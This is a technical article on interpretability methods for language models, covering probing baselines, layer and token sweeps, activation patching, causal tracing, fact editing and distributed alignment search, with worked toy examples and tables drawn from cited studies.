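The simplest safeguard is to fit the same decoder to the same architecture with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network learned. Without this comparison, Sutter and colleagues' 100% on indirect object identification would have looked like evidence of something the network had learned.

The comparison can still mislead when the current word reveals the variable, as "keys" reveals that the subject is plural. The decoder then does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, even though the trained one may well depend on that information to choose the verb. The equal scores show only that training wasn't needed to make the variable readable at that word.

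Training can even make a variable harder to find. In the two smallest Pythia models, nonlinear maps aligned less well after full training than at random initialisation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training. Subtracting the random-initialisation baseline would give a negative score for these models, which is hard to interpret because a model can't have less than no representation of a variable. Researchers should therefore report the trained and baseline scores instead of only their difference.

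### Decoders that answer in words

Some recent decoders are themselves language models. The researcher takes an activation from the model under study, inserts it into the decoder in place of a token embedding, and adds a question such as "Is the subject of the sentence plural?" The decoder generates a sentence in response, so the researcher doesn't have to fix a list of labels in advance. But such a decoder is extremely powerful and has already learned a great deal of grammar, medicine and geography.

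Suppose a model reads a note about a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and a dislike of bright light, and a decoder answers "meningitis" when asked about the model's activation. The model may have worked out the diagnosis, or the activation may have held only the symptoms and the decoder made the diagnosis itself. The decoder could also have guessed because the question mentioned an infection of the brain. SipIt shows that text can be recovered from activations in practice, at least with access to every position, so each test needs to rule out the possibility that the decoder did the reasoning.

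Control tasks don't help much when the decoder is a language model. It will probably do badly at reproducing random labels, since it tends to give sensible answers. It would therefore look very selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure, even if it had inferred every answer itself instead of reading it from the representation.

Better controls change what the decoder receives. Its accuracy with only the question shows how much it can guess, and its accuracy with the question and the original text, in place of the activation, shows how much it can infer from the input. If it answers 90% of questions correctly whether it receives the activation or the text, the experiment gives no evidence that the model under study had inferred anything. Researchers should also test the decoder on activations from an early layer, where the model has had little chance to reason.

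The most informative test cases are those in which the model under study and the decoder differ in what they have learned. If the model encodes Sydney as the capital of Australia and the decoder outputs "Canberra", the answer comes from the decoder's own training. A researcher can create such cases by training one copy of the model on invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country, and keeping another copy without this training. She then gives both copies the same prompt, which names the country but not the capital. If the decoder outputs the invented capital for the trained copy but not for the other, it must have got the answer from the activation, because the answer is in neither the prompt nor the decoder's training.

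### A rule for reporting

Sutter and colleagues note that the old debate over how complex a probe should be was never resolved, and they recommend deciding case by case. That is reasonable, but readers then can't tell whether a result depends on the choice. Researchers can avoid this by reporting accuracy for decoders of several strengths, each compared with the same baselines.

Shi and colleagues distinguish four families of decoder that make a useful starting point: linear decoders; linear decoders followed by a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU; methods that search for a small set of features that would produce the activation; and all possible functions. The last family is a theoretical limit, so in practice a researcher would fit networks of increasing size. She should decide which decoders to try before looking at any results.

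A report on grammatical number at "cabinet" might look like this, with invented figures. Half the phrases are plural, and all tests use phrases held out from fitting.

| Decoder | Trained network | Untrained network | Random labels | Trained network, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear | 96% | 62% | 64% | 95% |
| One hidden layer, 50 units | 98% | 81% | 85% | 96% |
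| One hidden layer, 5,000 units | 99% | 97% | 98% | 96% |

If the paper had reported only the largest decoder's 99%, a reader would have learned almost nothing, because the same decoder reaches 97% on a network that has not been trained on any sentences. The linear decoder is slightly less accurate, but it beats both baselines by more than 30 points and still works on nouns that weren't in its training data. The claim should therefore name the linear format and report the 96% accuracy alongside the baselines of 62% and 64%. If only the largest decoder had passed the threshold, with baselines this high, the researcher could still say that the activation carries the information but would have no evidence about its format.

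## Location: layer, token position and component

"The model represents the subject's number in layer 9" can mean that a component in layer 9 writes the number into the residual stream, that a decoder can read the number from the activations after layer 9, whichever component wrote it, or that a component in layer 9 reads the number and uses it to choose between "is" and "are". Each of these claims needs a different experiment, and each may be true of a different layer in the same network.

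### Where the network writes and where a decoder can read

Layers add to the residual stream without clearing it first. If $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s attention heads and MLP at position $i$, the vector after layer $L$ is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\big).$$

If a head in layer 4 adds a vector for "plural" at the token "cabinet", that vector stays in the residual stream at every later layer unless some component adds its opposite. A decoder can therefore recover grammatical number at layers that neither compute nor use it.

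A decoder's accuracy can even peak at a layer that adds nothing that depends on the property being decoded. Suppose a decoder uses the sign of the activation along one direction to tell whether a subject is singular or plural. An attention head in an earlier layer adds +1 along that direction for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, while unrelated information about the phrase adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. The decoder is then right 84% of the time. In layer 9, other heads add information about the topic that happens to cancel half of this variation, reducing the standard deviation to 0.5. Accuracy rises to 98% and peaks there, although nothing layer 9 added depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

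To find the layer that wrote the number, the researcher can take the decoder's weights $w$ and split its reading into one term for each component:

$$w^{\top}x_i^{(9)} = w^{\top}x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{9}\big(w^{\top}a_i^{(l)} + w^{\top}m_i^{(l)}\big).$$

She averages each term over plural phrases and subtracts its average over singular ones. In the example, the difference is 2 for the layer 4 attention term and 0 for all the others. The calculation measures only one direction, so if layer 7 copied grammatical number to a new direction, it would miss the copy. Repeating it with decoders fitted at several layers reduces that risk.

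Decoding accuracy can also stay flat across layers while the signal weakens relative to the rest of the vector. Most transformers rescale the vector before each layer uses it. If the vector's length grows from 10 to 40 between layers 4 and 20, and the part that encodes "plural" stays the same size, that part shrinks to a quarter of its former share. A decoder fitted at layer 20 makes up for this with larger weights, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the change.

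### Sweeping a decoder over layers and positions

To search for a location, researchers usually start by collecting activations after every layer at every token position of interest. They fit a separate decoder for each combination of layer and position, then compare the scores. Because phrases differ in length, researchers should match positions by role, such as "the subject noun" or "the last word before the verb", rather than by their number in the sequence.

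The tested locations should include a token position where the decoder should score no better than chance. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at "The" is the same whether the next word is "key" or "keys". If half the phrases are plural and a decoder at "The" still scores 60%, the phrases differ in some other way that predicts the label.

The best cell in a large grid will probably score above chance even if no cell contains the information being decoded. A grid of 32 layers and three token positions has 96 cells. On 100 test phrases, a decoder that guesses between two equally likely answers has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of 96 independent scores would be about 62% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The researcher should choose the cell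 on one set of phrases and report its accuracy on another.

A sweep supports a formation claim for each cell that passes the threshold. A sudden rise between two adjacent layers is better evidence of where the variable was written than the peak is, because it shows where the variable became readable at that position. Either attention brought the information from another token, or the layer turned information that was already there into a form the decoder can read. The sweep doesn't show which happened, or whether anything reads the variable afterwards.

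### Why the middle layers?

In layer sweeps of language models, the clearest linear encodings tend to appear in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained why, and the theory covers only the last layer.

Park and colleagues' theorems depend on the softmax in the model's last step. Lee and colleagues review a result by Jiang and colleagues that this softmax and the usual training loss promote linear structure. Neither the theorems nor this result applies to a middle layer, because its output goes to more attention heads and MLPs before the softmax.

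In experiments on sentiment and toxic language, both decoding and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Results for political perspective are also best in the middle layers, while scores for time and place rise until about halfway through the network and then level off. The surveyed studies that found nonlinear encodings found them most often in the last layer. Skean and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025 for why middle layers often provide better representations than the last one, but Lee and colleagues still consider it an open problem why *linear* encodings in particular are more common in the middle layers.

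Part of the puzzle may arise because the theory and the middle-layer decoders concern different variables. The final activation at the last token only has to score possible next tokens, and the theory is about concepts that distinguish those tokens, such as "king" and "queen". Decoders in the middle layers are often used to detect properties of the text so far, which may no longer matter once the model has computed its next word. If so, a plateau would be unsurprising, and a decline would occur only for variables that the next word doesn't depend on.

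This is easy to test by comparing "The keys to the old cabinet" with "Will the keys to the old cabinet". The verb that follows the first phrase depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but the question can continue with "fit" in either case. If the explanation is right, a linear decoder should find the subject's number in the middle layers for both, but its accuracy in the last layer should drop much more for the question.

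### Activation patching over the same grid

Patching one cell of the grid at a time shows where a difference between two prompts affects the output. Let "The key to the old cabinet" be the base, whose run the researcher alters, and "The keys to the old cabinet" the source of the new activation. If $s$ is the score of "are" minus the score of "is", the effect of the cell is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}}} .$$

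An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the scores, and 1 means it changed them as much as changing the prompt did.

Imagine a 12-layer network in which a single head in layer 4 copies the number from the subject noun to "cabinet", and nothing else reads it at the noun. The two grids would look like this:

| After layer | Decoder at the noun | Patch at the noun | Decoder at "cabinet" | Patch at "cabinet" |
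|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

After layer 6, the number is still perfectly readable at the noun, but changing it there has no effect because the only component that reads it has already run. Patches at the noun stop having an effect at the layer where patches at "cabinet" start to have one, so the two columns together locate the transfer more precisely than either does alone.

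A large effect means that something in that cell matters to the output, but it doesn't identify the variable, since "key" and "keys" differ as words as well as in number. A large effect is even less informative near the output. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word only from the activation at the last token, so replacing that activation has an effect of 1 for every pair of prompts and every variable.

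Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, swept layers and token positions in a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions. One prompt states that coconuts are brown and asks the model to pick their colour from four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the correct answer is C. For each combination of layer and position, they trained a small subspace and patched that instead of the whole activation. The benchmark defines two or three positions for each task, and the sweep took 1,188 training runs.

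Patches worked best at the letter of the correct option in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Scores were high through most of the network when the better position was used at each layer. A researcher who tested only the last token would have concluded that the variable first appears in late layers, when it was already present at the option letter in early ones.

An early effect at this position doesn't show that the model has already found the answer, because the benchmark uses the correct answer to decide which letter to patch. Replacing C with D at that token before the first layer relabels the brown option, so a model that can answer the question will now output D. At the point where the early effect appears, the model may have encoded only the option's label.

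Muratore and Mathis report both the best layer and the average over all layers, and the two can rank methods differently. For the answer letter on a set of science questions in Gemma 2 2B, patching the whole activation scored 100% at its best layer, and patching their learned subspace scored 98%. Averaged over all layers, the whole activation scored 63% and the subspace 95%. The 100% score is hardly evidence for a location, because patching the whole activation is bound to work near the output.

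A whole activation also mixes several variables. In one test in layer 17, the two prompts differed in the place of the correct option and in the option letters. Copying the whole last-token activation from one prompt (the source) into the other made the model pick the option in the same place as the source's correct option in 45.5% of cases, and output the source's own letter in 13.6%. Copying only the learned subspace gave rates of 66.7% and 9.1%.

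### From a cell to a head or an MLP

Once patching has identified a layer and position, the researcher can split the layer's update into the outputs of its attention heads and MLP and patch each separately. An effect from the MLP means the difference passes through a computation at that position. An effect from a head means the difference passes through information the head gathered, and the head's attention weights suggest which tokens that information came from. Claims about a head's queries and keys still have to name both positions and avoid relying on angles between those vectors.

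In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clean example because they inserted the information themselves. They added a concept's vector to the activation at one of ten labelled tokens, left the text unchanged, and asked the model to name the altered token or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, three models named the right token in 44% to 66% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures cover only concepts that each model had done well on in earlier trials.

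To find the layer where the position becomes readable at the last token, they clustered that token's activations at each layer and checked how well the clusters matched the altered positions. The match improved sharply between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-4B, layers 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 28 and 29 in Gemma-3-12B.

They then took one head at a time and replaced its output at the last token with its output from a run without the added vector. For most heads, this made almost no difference to accuracy. In each model, the largest drops came from one or two heads in the layer where the match had improved. These heads attended more to the token immediately after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to the token after a different candidate, the models most often named the new position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

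The researchers wrote the vector at one token, the heads picked up the information at the next token, and it could be read at the end of the prompt. Some earlier component must have moved the information forward one token. The head-by-head search could not have found that component, because it only patched outputs at the last position.

Whether the model reports any change depends on different heads. Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for groups of 32 heads, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all the heads in each model, that together raise or lower the rate at which the model names a position. They then combined these heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one token with the later heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another token. The model usually named the vector's position in the second run. Whether a token was altered and which token it was are thus two variables, and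 a claim should give a location for each.

A claim about location can also depend on how many components read the encoding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses "verbalizable" for representations that a model can put into words, and takes "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available to many separate processes at once. In a transformer, the natural counterpart would be an encoding that many later components read. A decoder sweep can't show that they read it, even if the variable is decodable in every layer from the middle onwards, because an encoding that no component reads can persist through the same layers. To test for a workspace in particular layers, a researcher would have to cut off one component at a time from the encoding and check that several different kinds of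 output change.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The best-known dispute about location began in 2022, when Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise. Restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store the fact, and changed the weights of one of them to replace the fact with another.

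Their edit alters the second matrix $W$ of an MLP. Let $k$ be the values of the MLP's neurons for the subject and $v$ the output that would lead to the new answer. Apart from a weighting that protects other facts, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k},$$

which gives $W'k = v$. Nothing in the formula requires $W$ to have stored the old fact. The edit can work in any layer whose neurons respond to this subject in a distinctive way, as long as later components read what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

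In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing finds the best layer to edit. They edited the same facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but knowing the tracing effect as well as the layer barely improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed.

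Later work found the same problem with edits to activations. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch optimised edits at attention heads that an earlier method had linked to truthful answers, and at randomly chosen heads. The edits at random heads could be just as effective. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control the output, but not that the model normally uses that location for the variable.

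Localisation can still help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues edited the components that retrieve a fact, which they found through a more detailed analysis of the mechanism. These edits held up better when the question took another form, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits guided by tracing methods. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact was gone, a stricter test than whether the new answer appears.

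A stored fact and an active value have different kinds of location. The connection between the Space Needle and Seattle is in the weights whatever the input, while an activation for "Seattle" exists only when an input produces it. Tracing shows where that value passes through the network in a particular run, and an edit shows where a new value can be inserted. Neither by itself locates the weights that hold the original fact.

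### The best layer for reading and the best layer for changing

Researchers often fit a decoder at every layer and steer at the layer where decoding works best. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, give evidence that this is an unreliable way to choose the layer. They studied 15 tasks in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they looked for a direction that separates two words that could fill the same context, such as "she" and "he". Their detection score measures how well a reading along the direction identifies the class, and their intervention score measures how much changing the model along it shifts the probability of the target word.

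The table compares the single layer that had the best detection score on validation data with a version that used all layers at once. It gives the share of comparisons in which the single layer did better on new data.

| Source of the direction | Single layer better for detection | Single layer better for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 56.9% | 30.9% |
| Difference in average activations | 87.8% | 32.1% |
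| Average gradient with respect to activations | 90.0% | 78.9% |
| Average gradient with respect to weights | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| All four | 83.7% | 52.6% |

A gradient here shows which small change in the activations or weights would raise the probability of one word relative to the other. Overall, the layer chosen for reading was clearly better for reading than all layers together, but for changing behaviour it did better only about half the time. With the common method of subtracting average activations, it did worse about two times in three.

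Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer by its detection score, so these figures don't show which layer would have been best for intervention. They measured both scores layer by layer only in the two smallest models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. In those models too, layers with strong detection did not necessarily have strong intervention effects. The results for activation gradients show that this mismatch depends on the method used to find the direction.

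The best token position can differ between decoding and intervention for a simpler reason. A sentence that continues with "she" and one that continues with "he" are identical up to the pronoun, and so are their activations. A decoder trained on the difference has to read at the pronoun, but an intervention meant to change the pronoun has to act before it. Drechsel and Herbold could check how much this matters with sparse autoencoders, whose latents don't depend on the comparison. Choosing the latent at the preceding position raised the average shift in probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below what the gradient methods achieved, so position is only part of the explanation.

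The layer where a feature is easiest to decode is sometimes also the layer where intervening on it has the largest effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. They computed a direction as the difference between the average representations of text and of images, and removed it while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it in layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. A decoder using this direction also performed best in layer 5.

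In another model, BAGEL, Zhang and colleagues built such a direction for the pathway that processes incoming images. A decoder using only this direction reached 73% accuracy, clearly higher than with random directions, but removing the direction did not harm spatial tasks more than other tasks. For the same kind of direction and task, the decoding and removal results agreed in one model and disagreed in the other, so each claim needs its own measurement of both.

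### How a search can miss the location

A component can be important and still have a patching effect near zero if another component makes up for its loss. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the score of "are", and a later head B adds whatever is needed to bring the score to 3. Removing A leaves the score at 3 because B then adds the 3. Removing B also leaves it at 3, because B adds nothing when A is present, but removing both lowers it to 0.

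Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small selects which of two names to repeat. When they disabled the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Testing every pair of heads would expose simple cases, but even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs. Removing A while holding all later components at their original outputs takes less computation. In the example, B then stays at 0 and the score falls by 3.

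Researchers can also infer redundant copies where there are none. In the model Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the image–text direction had an effect in two separate ranges, layers 0 to 7 and layers 24 to 31. The drops in accuracy for the two ranges were almost perfectly correlated across tasks (0.97), which they took as a sign of redundant copies. But removing the direction in the early range alone reduced accuracy on the navigation task from 41.6% to zero, which a working redundant copy should have prevented. Two stages of one process would explain the correlation at least as well. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the direction from real photographs instead of artificial image tokens, the early effect remained and the selective effect in the late range disappeared.

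A variable can also be spread across so many cells that no single one stands out. If ten heads in different layers each supply a tenth of the signal for "plural", patching any one of them changes the score by only a tenth, which is easy to mistake for noise. Patching the whole residual stream after the last of the ten would have the full effect. So when patching the residual stream has an effect but patching any single component has no clear effect, the researcher should patch groups of components together, as Zou and colleagues did with their 32 heads. If a variable may be spread over several positions, the researcher should likewise patch those positions together. In Tigges and colleagues' experiment, removing sentiment at the commas caused less than half the loss that removing it everywhere did.

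Perhaps the easiest mistake is to find a direction in one layer and use it in another without checking that it still represents the same thing. Zhang and colleagues computed one direction for Chameleon-7B from its embedding table and applied it throughout the network. Removing it in layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points, but there was hardly anything to remove. Once the average activation is subtracted, that direction holds less of the variation in layer 20 than a random direction does. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the information by that layer, since it may hold the information along another direction.

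In the larger Chameleon-30B, the direction from the embedding table had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layer range and strength, which would normally count as good evidence against the claim. Zhang and colleagues then computed a separate direction in each layer from real images together with text. These directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one, and removing them in the middle layers reduced accuracy on the navigation task by 33 percentage points more than on the control task.

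Before using one direction in several layers, a researcher should fit a decoder in each layer and test it in all the others. Suppose a decoder fitted in layer 5 scores 95% in that layer and 55% in layer 20, while one fitted in layer 20 scores 94% in layer 20. The variable is then readable in both layers but along different directions, so an intervention in layer 20 should use a direction estimated in layer 20.

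## Testing whether the network uses the encoding

Decoding "plural" from the activation at "cabinet" doesn't show that the network uses that encoding to choose "are". To test this, a researcher predicts how the output would change if the variable took another value, changes the encoding during a run, and compares the result with her prediction. She has to make the prediction first, because almost any large enough change to an activation will alter the output somehow.

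### Removal, steering and interchange

The toy network with two inputs shows how much each kind of intervention can establish. Layer 1 holds $(a, b)$, and $u + v$ always equals $|a+b|$, so for any pair of numbers in that layer the output is

$$|a + b| - 1 .$$

For the four real inputs, this equals the product $ab$.

Removal replaces the activation's component in a subspace with its average over many inputs. The first coordinate averages 0, so removing it leaves $(0, b)$, and the output is 0 for every input. The network therefore needs this coordinate. But removing the second coordinate also makes every output 0, so this result doesn't show which of the two variables the first coordinate encodes. Removal is weak evidence about content, but it is good evidence that something in this subspace at this location matters, provided that removing random subspaces of the same size has less effect.

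To change $a$ from +1 to −1 by steering, the researcher adds the vector $(-2, 0)$. The input $(1, -1)$ becomes $(-1, -1)$, and the output correctly changes from −1 to +1. This gives more evidence about content than removal does, because she predicted the direction of the change, and it also tests whether the format is additive. But if $a$ is already −1, as in $(-1, -1)$, the same vector produces $(-3, -1)$ and an output of 3, although the product can only be +1 or −1. A failure may therefore mean only that the vector was too long for that input.

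An interchange intervention avoids the problem of length by taking the new value from a run on another input. The content determines the predicted answer for each pair of inputs, the format determines which part of the activation to replace, and the location determines where to replace it. Success on many varied pairs therefore supports all three together, but a failure doesn't show which one was wrong.

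### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, the researcher rarely knows in advance which directions to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns them. Let $h_b$ be the activation for the base input at the chosen location, $h_s$ the activation for the source input at the same location, and $U$ a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is

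$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The matrix $UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so the new activation matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the same operation as rotating both activations, exchanging chosen coordinates, and rotating back.

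To learn $U$, the researcher needs a simple model of the task that contains the variable. For each pair of inputs, she works out what the simple model would output for the base if the variable had the source's value. She then runs the network with the swap and adjusts $U$ to make that answer more likely, without changing the network's weights. Afterwards she tests $U$ on new pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of the $N$ test pairs on which the two answers agree:

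$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after the swap} = \text{simple model's answer}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

In the toy network, let the base be $(1, -1)$ and the source be $(-1, 1)$. If the first coordinate encodes $a$, swapping it should make the output the product of the source's $a$ and the base's $b$, which is $(-1)(-1) = +1$. The swap gives $(-1, -1)$, and the output changes from −1 to +1, as predicted. If the direction $(1, 1)$ carried $a$, swapping the component along it should also change the output to +1. But both activations have component 0 along that direction, so the swap leaves the output at −1, and $(1, 1)$ does not carry $a$.

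There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The source and base have different values of $a$ in eight of them, so the output should change in those eight and stay the same in the other eight.

| Swapped at layer 1 | Correct when $a$ differs | Correct when $a$ is the same |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Component along $(1, 1)$ | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Component along $(1, -1)$ | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
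| Both coordinates | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Nothing | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Every row except the top one has an accuracy of 50%, including the row with no intervention. An intervention's accuracy means little unless we also know the accuracy on the same pairs without it.

Grant and colleagues applied DAS to small networks that read a series of demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens. If the base input has three demonstration tokens and the source input has five, moving the count from the source to the base at the trigger should make the network produce five responses. In recurrent networks, they found a variable that behaves this way. It rises by one with each demonstration token and falls by one with each response. But the quality of the alignment depended on the architecture, network size and task details, and it sometimes failed altogether.

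### A benchmark and its baselines

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes a comparison of methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a given variable. The comparison uses only inputs that the model answers correctly. One method is DAS, others select individual coordinates of the activation or latents of a sparse autoencoder, and the crudest swaps the whole activation. Muratore and Mathis later added random subspaces of the same size as those DAS uses. The table gives interchange accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. Its first two rows are from multiple-choice questions.

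| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected latents | Whole activation | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 95% | 84% | 73% | 61% | 19% |
| Position of the answer | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% | 33% |
| City's continent | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% | 61% |
| City's country | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| City's language | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% | 55% |
| Carry in addition | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% | 26% |

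DAS ought to do well, since it is the only method here that uses the expected answers to construct its directions. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. This counts against the assumption that these latents are the natural units for finding an already named variable.

The three rows about cities come from RAVEL, a dataset of questions about entities and their attributes. Suppose we are testing a subspace that is meant to encode a city's continent. Half of the base prompts are questions about the continent, and after a swap the answer should be the source city's continent. The other half are about something else, and their answers should not change. A subspace that has no effect, like the direction $(1, -1)$ in the toy network, gets the second half right. The random score for continents is probably above 50% because two cities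 are sometimes on the same continent. Swapping the whole activation changes all the attributes, so it fails on many prompts in the second half.

On this scale, the 57% for a city's country is only 7 points better than random. Muratore and Mathis write that their method's accuracy on RAVEL follows that of the random subspace across all layers. This fits their averages over layers, which are only 2 to 7 points above random, but not their best layers, which are 9 to 18 points above the best random ones. The evidence that the models keep these attributes in separate subspaces is therefore weak at most layers and reasonable at some. Reporting the two halves of the test separately would make this much easier to see.

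The benchmark also includes a variable for which accuracy is uninformative. In sentences where GPT-2 small must choose between two names, changing the encoded identity of the repeated name should alter the size of the model's preference but not which name it prefers, so an intervention that does nothing gets 100% accuracy. The benchmark instead measures the squared error in the difference between the two names' scores. The published error for DAS on this variable is 2.08. Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they ran DAS themselves and 3.69 with a random subspace, so the advantage of DAS over random was about half what the published error implies.

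Scores on the benchmark have since risen. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition where one team extended DAS with non-linear steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, both of the team's methods raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its language from 63% to 72%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before concluding that the methods found variables the model really has. The methods' extra power probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because the method that adds only a fixed non-linear function did about as well as the one that adds a small trained network. Running both on a model with random weights would test this directly.

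### Checking that other variables stay the same

RAVEL tests only the side effects that its designers thought of. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, give the problem a general form. They score an intervention for completeness $C$, which is how thoroughly it changes the encoding of the target variable, and for selectivity $S$, which is how little it changes the encodings of other variables. Its reliability is the harmonic mean of the two,

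$$\frac{2CS}{C + S} ,$$

which is low if either score is low. An edit with a completeness of 0.95 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.46.

Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they compared. Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. More complete and reliable interventions also had larger effects on the models' output, so a small effect may come from an incomplete edit rather than from a variable the model hardly uses. They measured completeness and selectivity with decoders, so the scores depend on how well the decoders detect what changed.

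For "The keys to the old cabinet", a researcher who swaps in the encoding of a singular subject should check that "are" becomes "is" and not "was", which would mean the tense had changed too. She should also use source sentences whose last noun is plural, such as "The key to the old cabinets". Then, if the swap carries over the number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's, the verb won't change to "is".

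Muratore and Mathis ran two further tests that narrow down the content. They took subspaces trained to carry the position of the correct option in questions labelled with uppercase letters, and applied them without retraining to questions with other labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every swap moved the answer as predicted. With digits in the source and uppercase letters in the base, 92% to 96% of swaps did. With digits in the base and uppercase letters in the source, only 45% to 49% did, compared with about 32% for a random subspace, even though the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace therefore encodes position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model doesn't rely on it alone when the labels are digits. A use claim for this subspace has to specify the kind of label in its input distribution.

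Their other test separates the correct answer from the answer the model will give. Using school science questions, they trained one subspace to transfer the correct answer and another to transfer the model's own answer. The model answered the source question wrongly in 111 test pairs. In 85.9% of these pairs, swapping the subspace trained on the model's own answers made the model respond to the base prompt with its answer to the source question, compared with 72.1% for the subspace trained on correct answers. Training only on correct answers may therefore produce a slightly wrong subspace, because the correct answer is a slightly wrong choice of variable.

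### How a successful intervention can mislead

As with edits to stored facts, a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally works that way. Joshi and colleagues warn that its effect may not generalise either. An edit that makes a model refuse the requests in a test set may fail against new ways of getting round its refusals. Two problems in particular can make an intervention produce the right output for the wrong reason.

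The intervention may push the activation outside its normal range. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions use only values that occur on actual inputs, but a swap that replaces only part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs on any input. In layer 2 of the toy network, the input $(1, 1)$ gives $(2, 0)$ and the input $(-1, -1)$ gives $(0, 2)$. Copying the second unit's value from $(0, 2)$ into $(2, 0)$ gives $(2, 2)$, although no input makes both units positive. The output is then 3, which a researcher who recorded only whether the output was positive would count as an ordinary +1.

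Limiting the size of the edit doesn't fully solve this. When Muratore and Mathis steer a model, they cap the length of the edit at the 95th percentile of the distances between activations for randomly paired prompts. That is sensible for steering, where nothing else limits the length of the vector. But the edit in the toy example would pass such a cap, because its length is 2 and the base and source activations are 2.83 apart.

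A better control compares edited activations with ordinary ones. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, measures how far each edited activation is from its nearest neighbour in the collection, and does the same for ordinary inputs that were not in the collection. In the toy network, the distances are 2 for the edited activation and 0 for ordinary ones. She can also choose pairs of inputs for which the combination of features she intends to create occurs in a real input. For example, swapping the subject's number between "The key to the old cabinet" and "The keys to the old cabinet" should bring each edited activation close to the other phrase's original activation in the directions that later layers use, which she can measure.

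*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range of activations, which don't affect the later layers, from harmful ones, which activate pathways that are normally inactive.

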